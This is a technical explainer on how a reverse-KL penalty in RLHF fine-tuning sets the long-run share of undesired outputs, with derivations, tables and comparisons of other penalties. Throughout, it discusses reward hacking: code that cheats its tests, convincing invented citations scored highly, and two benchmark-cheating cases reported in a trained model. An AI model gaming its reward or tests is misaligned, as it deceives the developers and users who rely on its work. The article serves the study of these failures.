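# How a reverse-KL penalty against a reference policy sets the long-run share of undesired outputs in RLHF-style fine-tuning

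## The training objective, the reference policy and the share of undesired outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model by sampling its responses, scoring each one with a reward, and making high-scoring responses more probable. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so training can raise it in ways that do not serve their goal, a failure known as reward hacking. Most versions of RLHF therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed earlier model, the reference policy. The penalty is usually the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, multiplied by a coefficient β.

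Two questions about this penalty matter when training a model to stop producing some kind of output, such as invented citations or code written to cheat its tests. The first is what share of responses would still be of that kind if training continued until the objective could rise no further. The second is whether the penalty stops reward hacking. The questions are related because the penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy's bad behavior as well as its good behavior.

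### The model, the starting point and the reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over all the responses it could write. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated this distribution as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions.

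*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, producing the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a second set, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the SFT model so that its responses scored well on the reward model. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other, so a one-point gap corresponds to a predicted probability of about 73% that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. Reward models of this kind correctly predicted 69.6% of the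 preferences of labelers whose data was not used in training.

A verifier is a program that replaces the reward model, and the rest of the training loop stays the same. The simplest kind, which *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses for reasoning problems, extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise, ignoring the reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 12-billion-parameter model for programming work, describes a code verifier that runs a test suite and returns the fraction of tests passed. A verifier avoids a reward model's errors in judging quality, but it can still accept bad work. *Tmax* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer's command line, used an AI judge to review its first 14,601 tasks. The judge labelled 76.4% of them as having a verifier too weak to test the full result, and the team rewrote most of those verifiers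 before the main training runs.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

With either kind of reward, the standard objective is

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

where the average runs over the training prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces. The reference is usually the SFT model, although *Off-Context GRPO* uses the base model. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the term for several reasons: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, it favours varied output, and it keeps the text coherent when the reward measures only style. The policy that maximises the objective has a closed form, the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β.

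KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it is not symmetric:

- Reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), is the average of ln(policy probability / reference probability) over responses drawn from the policy.
- Forward KL, KL(reference || policy), is the average of ln(reference probability / policy probability) over responses drawn from the reference.

Both divergences are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, but they differ on rare outputs. Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 1%, and training changes only how often that response appears. The two divergences are then as follows, in nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

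| Policy's probability for the rare response | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 4.61 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| 0% | 0.010 | infinite |

Reverse KL increases a lot when a rare response becomes common, because the policy then produces it often and each instance has a high ratio of policy probability to reference probability. Removing the response entirely adds almost nothing to reverse KL, which averages only over responses the policy produces. Forward KL becomes infinite in that case, because the reference still produces the response one time in a hundred and the policy gives it zero probability.

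The penalty for making the rare response more likely is still modest once multiplied by β. At β = 0.05, a policy that produces only that response incurs a penalty of 0.05 × 4.61, or 0.23 points of reward. If the response cheats and scores 0.25 points more than any other, this policy does better on the objective than the unchanged reference. Only a response with zero probability under the reference is ruled out however large its finite reward, because giving it any probability makes the reverse KL infinite.

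Authors use different nicknames for the two directions of KL, so the formula is a more reliable way to tell which one a paper means. For example, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call forward KL "zero-forcing" in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, while most authors use that term for reverse KL.

### How training estimates the penalty

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training programs estimate the reverse KL from samples. In the procedure Lambert describes in *Regularization*, the policy generates a response, both models compute the probability of each token in it, and the program subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's for each token and adds up the differences. For example, if the policy gives the tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference gives them 0.25, 0.8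 and 0.6, the differences are 0.69, 0 and 0.41. They sum to 1.10 nats, so at β = 0.05 the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.055. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward is typically given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied at each token.

A single sample gives a negative estimate when the reference policy assigns it a higher probability than the current policy does. The KL is the average over many samples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a successor to PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, avoids negative values by using a different estimator. Its penalty for each token is y − 1 − ln y, where y is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. This is never below zero, and it has the same average as the first estimator when the samples come from the current policy.

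In practice the samples often come from a slightly older copy of the policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the estimate then needs a correcting weight, which GRPO omits, so its updates do not in general follow the gradient of its objective. The objective's calculated optimum is therefore only an approximate guide to the policy a GRPO run approaches.

### The undesired share

Each possible response to a prompt is either desired or undesired. The undesired share, p, is the probability that the policy gives an undesired response, and p0 is the same probability under the reference policy. The reward gap, s, is the training reward of undesired responses minus that of desired ones. It is negative when undesired responses score lower and positive when they score higher, as when a cheating program passes tests that honest attempts fail.

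*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL, a standard identity, to split the penalty into two parts. One depends only on how probability divides between the desired and undesired classes, and the other on how it shifts within each class. The second part is never negative, so p and p0 alone determine the smallest possible penalty for moving the undesired share from p0 to p.

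The steady-state share, p*, is the undesired share of the policy that maximises the objective. The trained share is the undesired share after a run of finite length, and it can be far from p*. Ziegler and colleagues compared a trained policy with the optimum in an experiment with a known reward function, which let them estimate the best attainable reward at each level of KL. After two million training samples, the policy's reward was still clearly below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

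Ziegler and colleagues measured how often their summarisation policies copied from the source text, before and after training with a reward model of human preferences. On news articles, with β at 0.1, the share of summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10.4% under the reference policy to 77.6% under the trained policy. On Reddit posts, with β at 0.03, it rose from 1.3% to 28.3%. Copying may not be a fault, since it kept the summaries accurate. In a factual check, 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained policy passed, against 6 of 30 from the reference. But labelers preferred the copied summaries even to human-written ones, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labelers were checking for copying because it was quick. The reward favoured copying, and its share rose this much even with the KL penalty applied throughout training.

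### What beta means, and the values in use

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* defines β as the penalty coefficient divided by the reward scale, and in places uses the inverse, 1/β, for which larger numbers mean a weaker penalty. Other papers write the coefficient as λ or γ. Papers also normalise rewards differently. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a variance of 1 under the reference policy, whereas standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of responses. With pass/fail rewards, this division doubles the reward's effective size when half the group passes and multiplies it by almost six when one response in 32 passes, so the same β restrains the policy less on hard prompts than on moderately difficult ones.

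Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty coefficient β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they set a target KL and adjusted β during training to reach it. Their controller computes the relative error, (KL − target) / target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerful text. A KL of 6 nats is enough to move a policy entirely onto a class of responses that makes up 0.25% of the reference's output. Some recent work still uses a controller. *Pixelis* (2026), on a model that reasons about images, adjusts β to target a KL of 0.15 nats per token. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture,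 *Lecture 10*, most current recipes that keep the penalty use a small constant β.

For training against reward models, published values of β range from 0.001 to 0.1. Work in 2019 used 0.1 and 0.03. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best and that both 0 and 2 did poorly. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used 0.001. *REBEL* (2024) used 0.05 for summarising Reddit posts. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.02 and 0.03 because training with those values improved the score on a gold reward model, a better measure of quality held back for checking. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used a fixed 0.001. Part of this variation comes from differences between reward models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter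 reward model worked with a lower β than a 13-billion-parameter one did.

With verifiers, β is smaller and often zero. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed without the penalty and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 on school mathematics problems. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, then removed the penalty. Without the penalty from the start, the variety of the model's output fell sharply within 40 steps. These papers used the penalty to stabilise learning rather than to restrain a policy that exploits its reward.

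Many others have dropped the penalty. Mellum2's developers set the coefficient to 0 and wrote that large open systems "have converged on omitting this term". The reasons given for dropping it have little to do with undesired outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the argument that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because a second model would not fit in the memory of two graphics processors. Lambert says that in the Tmax project a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β = 0 and instead limits drift from the recent policy that generated the samples. He also holds that verifiers are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, which may well be right on average. Still, a light check of the finished *Tmax* model found two clear cases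 of cheating on a benchmark. Both scored zero, and without a matching run at a positive β, it is unclear whether a penalty would have prevented them.

When β = 0, the objective no longer depends on the reference policy, which matters only as the starting point for training. The optimal policy then produces no undesired responses if their reward is even slightly lower than that of desired responses, and only undesired responses if it is slightly higher.

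## Two kinds of output: the steady-state formula with numbers

If every undesired response to a prompt earns one reward and every desired response earns another, the steady-state share p* depends only on the reference policy's undesired share p0, the reward gap s, and β. The formula for p* follows from the optimal probability of each response.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, ref(y) its probability under the reference policy, and r(y) its reward. The quantity to maximise is

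Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible responses. The probabilities must also add up to 1. A Lagrangian imposes this condition by subtracting λ(Σ π(y) − 1) from the objective, where λ is an unknown constant. At the maximum, the derivative of the result with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ref(y)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives ln(π(y) / ref(y)) = r(y)/β − 1 − λ/β. The last two terms are the same for every response, so they only rescale the whole distribution. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

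π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the objective is strictly concave, so the point where the derivative is zero is its only maximum, rather than a minimum or one of several peaks. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a proof without calculus in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They rearrange the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π || π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so only π* maximises the objective. An unfinished training run therefore falls short of the maximum by β KL(π || π*).

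### From single responses to the undesired share

Adding up π*(y) over the undesired responses gives p*, and adding it up over the desired ones gives 1 − p*. Dividing one sum by the other removes Z and leaves the odds of an undesired output:

p*/(1 − p*) = p0/(1 − p0) × (average of exp(r/β) over undesired outputs) / (average of exp(r/β) over desired outputs)

Both averages run over the reference policy's own outputs. If the reward is constant within each class, their ratio is exp(s/β). Writing logit p for the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the formula becomes

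logit p* = logit p0 + s/β

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* derives the same relation for a verifier that gives 1 to valid outputs and 0 to the rest. The share of valid outputs in that paper corresponds to the undesired share here, with a reward gap of +1.

Because s/β is finite, p* can be exactly 0 or 1 only if p0 already is. Punishment therefore makes an undesired output rarer but doesn't eliminate it. The effect is exponential in s/β, so the remaining share can be extremely small. The table shows the steady-state share for a reward gap of one point in either direction.

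| β | From p0 = 1%, s = −1 | From p0 = 1%, s = +1 | From p0 = one in a million, s = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 0.0068% | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002% | 99.99998% | 99.8% |

The reward gap s and β affect the final share only through their ratio, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves the share unchanged. For example, s/β is 5 for a cheating response worth an extra 0.25 points at β = 0.05 and for one worth an extra 1 point at β = 0.2. In both cases, a starting share of 1% rises to 60%.

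Lowering β reduces the share of undesired outputs if the reward punishes them and raises it if the reward favours them. A developer who lowers β to remove invented citations also weakens the restraint on any other fault that the reward favours.

### How little protection rarity gives

A rewarded behavior reaches half of all outputs when s/β cancels the reference's log odds, which happens at

β = s / ln((1 − p0)/p0)

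For s = 1, this threshold is 1/4.6, or about 0.22, when p0 = 1%, and 1/13.8, or about 0.07, when p0 is one in a million. Making the behavior ten thousand times rarer therefore reduces the β below which it becomes the majority of outputs by only a factor of three. The reference policy's protection against a rewarded behavior grows only with the logarithm of the behavior's rarity.

Commonly used values of β are often below these thresholds. At β = 0.02, a one-point gap would make any behavior with a reference probability above about 2 × 10⁻²² the majority of outputs at steady state. A run that draws a few million responses would almost certainly never sample an output that rare, so its share in the trained model could stay at zero even if its steady-state share is close to 1. A gap of 0.1 points is more realistic for a small flaw in a reward model. At the same β, that gap is enough for any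 behavior that starts above about 0.7% to become the majority, and a run would sample such a behavior often.

At the threshold of β = 0.22, a behavior that makes up 1% of the reference policy's outputs rises to 50% with a one-point reward advantage and falls to about 0.01% with a one-point disadvantage.

The formula can also be solved for the β that produces a chosen share of valid outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* recommends this because the share is easier to interpret than β. To make 90% of outputs valid with a reward of 1 for validity, β must be about 0.23 if the reference policy is valid 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is valid half the time. A reference that is already valid 90% of the time needs no change, which corresponds to an infinite β. Comparing reference models at one fixed β therefore mixes the effect of the penalty's strength with the effect of the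 reference's quality. The paper suggests estimating the reference's valid share by running the verifier on a batch of its samples. This is easy for common behaviors but much harder for an undesired output that appears once in a million responses. For rare outputs, p* is nearly proportional to p0, so an estimate of p0 that is ten times too low makes the predicted share about ten times too low.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the overall steady-state share depends on how p0 varies across prompts as well as on its average. Suppose the reference policy's undesired share, p0, averages 1%, with s = +1 and β = 0.2. If p0 is 1% on every prompt, the steady-state share is 60%. If p0 is 10% on one prompt in ten and zero on the others, the share rises to 94% on the affected prompts but is only 9.4% overall. Concentration has the opposite effect when the reward penalizes the undesired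 output. With s = −1, a uniform 1% falls to 0.0068%. If the undesired output instead makes up 99% of the reference policy's responses to one prompt in a hundred and none elsewhere, its steady-state share is 40% on that prompt and 0.40% overall, nearly 60 times higher than in the uniform case. A developer who measures only the average could therefore miss a few prompts on which the undesired output remains common after training.

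### Capping the divergence

Some training setups target a fixed KL instead of using a fixed β, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their controller. The corresponding problem is to maximise the average reward while keeping the KL at or below a cap. Its Lagrangian has the same form as before, with β as the multiplier on the cap, so the optimum still reweights the reference by exp(r/β). But β now takes whatever value makes the KL equal to the cap.

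With two classes and constant rewards, the KL cost of moving the undesired share from p0 to p is

p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))

Raising the share of undesired outputs from 1% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.6 × ln 60 + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.99), or 2.46 − 0.36, which is about 2.1 nats. If the policy produces only undesired outputs, the divergence is ln(1/p0), or 4.6 nats. For a behavior that starts at one in a million, the corresponding divergences are 7.6 and 13.8 nats.

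These are small amounts compared with the KL that training often allows. Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats would let a one-in-a-million behavior reach 48% and 76% of outputs, respectively, if the reward favoured it and all of the divergence went into it. The target of 0.15 nats per token in *Pixelis* adds up to 15 nats over a 100-token response, enough to switch completely to a behavior that starts at one in three million.

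The size of the reward gap also has a different effect under a cap. With a penalty at β = 0.2, a gap of 0.001 points raises a 1% behavior to only 1.005%. With a cap of 2.1 nats and no other way to gain reward, the same gap raises it to 60%, because the best policy uses the whole allowance for any positive gap. In real training, other improvements also use the allowance, so a behavior that gains little reward per nat would usually get less of it. A cap helps the developer when the behavior is punished. Removing a 1% behavior entirely uses only 0.01 nats, so under a cap of 2.1 nats the optimal share can be exactly zero.

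*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that a KL constraint does not reliably control an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. The KL values above suggest one reason for concern. A model trained to predict text gives at least a little probability to almost any response, and moving entirely to a response with reference probability p produces a KL divergence of only log(1/p).

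### When rewards vary within a class

In practice, undesired outputs do not all earn the same reward, so the general formula averages exp(r/β) over each class, which gives extra weight to high rewards. When β is large, the comparison between the classes depends mainly on their average rewards. As β falls, the highest-scoring members of each class count for more, until they determine the result.

Suppose honest answers earn 1 point and make up 99% of the reference policy's output. The other 1% contain invented citations. One in a hundred of these is convincing enough that the reward model gives it 1.5 points, and the rest earn 0. Answers with invented citations average 0.015 points, far below honest answers, so the reward seems to discourage them.

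| β | Steady-state share of invented citations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0.2 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 69% |

Lowering β first reduces invented citations, then makes them the majority. The constant-reward formula, applied to the average gap of −0.985, would give a share of about 3 in 100 billion at β = 0.05. The one-half threshold is more accurate if applied only to the convincing fakes. They start at one in ten thousand and score 0.5 points higher than honest answers, so they become as common as honest answers at β = 0.5/9.2, or about 0.054.

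A developer who checks the average reward of undesired outputs could therefore be wrong about whether their share will rise or fall. The relevant figures are the highest rewards that undesired outputs can earn and how often the reference policy produces the outputs that earn them. If reward errors have no upper limit, the average of exp(r/β) can be infinite.

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to image-generating models. If two images are equally likely under the reference policy and the worse one scores higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. In a small simulation, a large β kept the model from increasing its reward, and a small β made its outputs collapse onto a few kinds. The paper's method applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples whose rewards look least trustworthy.

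### The mode-collapse result

A policy whose optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs also loses variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this loss, known as mode collapse, often comes from the objective itself and not from a failure to optimise it. Their argument compares two responses. Dividing one optimal probability by the other gives

ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = ln(ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

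At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by more than 10⁴³. When β is this small, slight differences in reward between good responses are enough for one of them to take nearly all the probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a policy that chooses among 100 tokens. In one group, each token had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%. In another, each token had a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. Tokens from the two groups have equal optimal probabilities at β = 0.25/1.9, or 0.132, which is the one-half threshold applied to a pair of responses. The trained policies switched from the more likely tokens to the higher-scoring ones as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. In this setting at least, they followed the calculated optimum closely.

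If two responses earn equal rewards, their ratio stays at its reference value for every β, so a correct answer that is rare under the reference stays rare relative to a common one. Both the paper and its revised version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), argue that with a low β or equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum under either forward or reverse KL tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

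The language-model experiment is harder to interpret. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the optimal policy would have kept the reference's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the runs went past the optimum. The formula also doesn't explain why a run would shift toward 2. The experiment therefore looks more like evidence about finite training than about the objective.

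Two other simulations support that interpretation. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) gave equal rewards to two separate regions of a 100-action space. GRPO kept both regions at every positive β, so the penalty preserved variety among equally good outputs in this simple setting.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* studies a case in which the model cannot represent the optimum. The policy generates sequences of three tokens, and the verifier accepts those whose first and last tokens match, about 35% of the reference's output. The last token can depend only on the middle one, so the policy cannot directly match it to the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and the other six valid sequences almost disappeared. The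 total valid share was still close to the 98.8% that the formula predicts. At β = 0.1, a single sequence had 97% of the probability. Even without this restriction on the model, exact gradient training still collapsed when β was small. The two-class formula can therefore predict the share of undesired outputs almost correctly even when the model has lost most of its variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to make the optimum more varied. They choose a threshold for a good response and use the good response most likely under the reference policy as an anchor. Every other good response then receives the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to its own. The extra term cancels the differences in reference probability, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum.

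In the integer task, many runs with this change produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers. The benefit was less clear for a chat model, where the reverse-KL version scored 1.45 on a separate reward model against 1.32 for GRPO, a difference smaller than the combined standard error. In a search for drug molecules, the reverse-KL version found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring candidates, against 6,569 for the standard method.

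The change is a disadvantage when an undesired response wrongly scores above the threshold, because that response becomes as likely as the anchor, however rare it was under the reference. Above the threshold, the method removes even the logarithmic protection that the ordinary penalty provides.

### The Bayesian reading

The optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability in proportion to the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. In the two-class case, exp(s/β) is the likelihood ratio, the factor that turns prior odds into posterior odds. With s = −1 and β = 0.2, this ratio is about 1/148, so prior odds of 1 to 99 for an undesired output become posterior odds of about 1 to 14,700, which is the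 0.0068% in the table.

Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to this posterior. This is variational inference, which looks for the closest match to a target distribution among those a given model can represent. Korbak and colleagues argue that this justifies the penalty better than the view that it simply holds back an optimiser. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also point out that a method based on forward KL, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. From this they conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

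Developers may choose a target distribution that does not express what they want, or training may fail to reach the target they chose. The steady-state share is the share of undesired outputs in the target distribution, so if the trained model's share differs from it, training has not reached the target.

For absolute rules, such as a dialogue system never cursing, Korbak and colleagues describe a different target, which can give zero probability to text that breaks the rule and leave the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged. With two constant rewards, the ordinary optimum approaches this filtered distribution as β falls towards zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains that training cannot simply minimise reverse KL to the filtered distribution, because a standard language model gives even forbidden sequences some probability, which makes the divergence infinite.

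Researchers who discussed the Bayesian reading online raised several objections. One was that the best policy for most tasks is deterministic and gives whichever response looks best given what the model knows. They argued that a developer who wants ten varied samples should reward variety directly, since closeness to the original text is a crude substitute. On this view, the penalty is useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's change enough for the reward model to keep up.

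Others replied that this assumes a reward good enough to maximise. Developers who doubt that they can reward truthfulness accurately have a reason to stay close to existing text, because the reward then only has to be right about similar text. For undesired outputs, the disagreement is about whether the reward or the reference is more trustworthy. The prior measures how often the reference produces a response, not how likely the response is to be good. If the reference invents citations in 1% of its answers, the prior odds of an invented citation are 1 to 99, even if the developers are certain that they want none. The prior helps when the reward wrongly favours invented citations, but it also counteracts a reward that correctly punishes them.

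Another objection was that the exact form of the penalty may not matter much when training changes the policy only slightly. PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each update, and with suitable settings it can work without the KL term. This is plausible for short runs, but the steady-state formula would then be of little use for predicting their results.

The strength of the update is also hard to justify as Bayesian inference. On Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, a one-point gap means preference odds of about 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by that same factor. At β = 0.02, a value they found worked well, it multiplies them by the factor's fiftieth power, as if fifty independent labelers had all given the same judgment. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β and does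 not explain why reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL.

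## The same two classes under other penalties

The formula logit p* = logit p0 + s/β depends on the shape of the reverse-KL penalty. Other penalties on the same two classes can leave very different shares of undesired outputs at the same β. The comparison below uses p0 = 1%, β = 0.5 and a reward gap s of −1 or +1.

Moving the undesired share from p0 to p changes the average reward by s(p − p0). The steady-state share therefore maximises sp − βD(p), where D(p) is the penalty before multiplying by β. If D is smooth and the best share lies strictly between 0 and 1, the extra reward from a small increase in that share equals the extra penalty, so s = βD′(p), where D′ is the slope of D.

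### Solving for the share

An absolute-difference penalty, β|p − p0|, has a constant slope on each side of p0. If |s| is below β, any move away from p0 adds more penalty than reward, so the share stays at p0. If |s| is above β, moving in the direction that raises reward always adds more reward than penalty, so the share jumps to 0 or 1, as it does with |s| = 1 and β = 0.5.

A squared penalty, β(p − p0)², has a slope of 2β(p − p0). Setting this equal to s gives

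p* = p0 + s/(2β)

cut off at 0 and 1. Here s/(2β) is −1 or +1, so the share again ends at 0 or 1. The squared penalty ignores how rare the behavior was to begin with. With a one-point punishment, β would have to exceed 50 for any of a 1% behavior to survive.

Chi-squared divergence divides each squared change in probability by the reference probability before adding them up. For two classes, the sum is (p − p0)²/p0 + (p − p0)²/(1 − p0), which simplifies to (p − p0)²/(p0(1 − p0)). The first-order condition then gives

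p* = p0 + s p0(1 − p0)/(2β)

again cut off at 0 and 1. The change is 0.99 percentage points in either direction, so the share ends at 0.01% or 1.99%.

Forward KL for two classes is p0 ln(p0/p) + (1 − p0) ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p)). Its slope is (p − p0)/(p(1 − p)), so the optimum solves

s p(1 − p) = β(p − p0)

With s = +1 this becomes p² − 0.5p − 0.005 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 51%. With s = −1 it becomes p² − 1.5p + 0.005 = 0, which gives 0.33%.

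The table also includes the square root of chi-squared, which one of the experiments below uses. For two classes this is |p − p0|/√(p0(1 − p0)), an absolute-difference penalty that is stronger when the behavior is rarer under the reference policy.

| Penalty, β = 0.5 | From 1%, s = −1 | From 1%, s = +1 | From one in a million, s = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared difference | 0% | 100% | 100% |
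| Forward KL | 0.33% | 51% | 50% |
| Reverse KL | 0.14% | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| Chi-squared | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.0002% |
| Root chi-squared | 1% | 1% | 0.0001% |

### Why the results differ

Whether a punished output can disappear completely depends on the penalty's slope as its probability approaches zero. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, solve the problem for f-divergences, a family that includes chi-squared and both directions of KL. Each member averages a convex function f of the ratio of policy to reference probability over the reference's outputs. For chi-squared, the optimal probability of a response is

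ref(y) × [1 + (r(y) − τ)/(2β)]

or zero if the bracket is negative, where τ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A low enough reward therefore removes a response entirely. In the two-class example with s = −1, this happens once β is 0.495 or less. Under either KL, the slope becomes infinitely steep near zero, so restoring a trace of the response always saves more penalty than it loses in reward. A real language model gives every response some probability, so even with chi-squared it can only approach zero.

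Lowering β also reduces punished outputs faster under reverse KL than under forward KL. For a rare behavior, reverse KL multiplies the starting share by about exp(−|s|/β), while forward KL multiplies it by about β/(β + |s|). At β = 0.1 and s = −1, a 1% behavior falls to 0.00005% under reverse KL and 0.091% under forward KL. Halving β to 0.05 divides the reverse-KL share by about 22,000 but roughly halves the forward-KL share.

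When the reward favours the behavior, the penalties differ mainly in how much the behavior's rarity under the reference policy helps limit it. The next table shows the β at which a behavior with a one-point reward advantage reaches half of all outputs or, under the two absolute-difference penalties, jumps past half. A lower figure means the penalty keeps the behavior below half at a smaller β.

| Penalty | Threshold from 1% | Threshold from one in a million |
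|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Forward KL | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Root chi-squared | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Chi-squared | 0.010 | 0.000001 |

Under forward KL, an undesired behavior's rarity in the reference policy gives almost no protection against it taking over. The penalty averages over the reference's outputs, nearly all of which are desired, so it mostly measures how much less often the policy gives desired responses. Under chi-squared, a behavior that is ten thousand times rarer needs a β about ten thousand times smaller before it takes over. Reverse KL lies between the two because its protection grows with the logarithm of the behavior's rarity.

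A chi-squared penalty holds back rare outputs that earn extra reward, whether they are good or undesired. It therefore seems the best choice only when the rare outputs are undesired and wrongly rewarded. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts and a correct answer earns one extra point of reward. At β = 0.02, the steady-state share of correct answers is almost 100% under reverse KL and only 2.6% under chi-squared.

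### A fine for each detected bad output

A developer can also subtract a fixed fine from the reward whenever a detector flags an undesired output. A fine of c points with a detection probability of d lowers the average reward of undesired outputs by cd, so the reward gap becomes s − cd and the rest of the formula stays the same. If s starts at +1, a fine of 4 points with a 50% chance of detection makes the gap −1. Under reverse KL at β = 0.5, this lowers the steady-state share of undesired outputs from 6.9% to 0.14%.

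This calculation assumes that every undesired output is equally likely to be caught. If the detector instead always catches half of them and always misses the other half, the missed half keeps its full reward advantage. The steady-state share is then 3.6%, and nearly all of it comes from outputs the detector misses.

An absolute-difference penalty has the same effect as subtracting β from the reward for each undesired output while the share of undesired outputs is above p0. Below p0, it has the same effect as adding β, because it also penalises reducing the share further.

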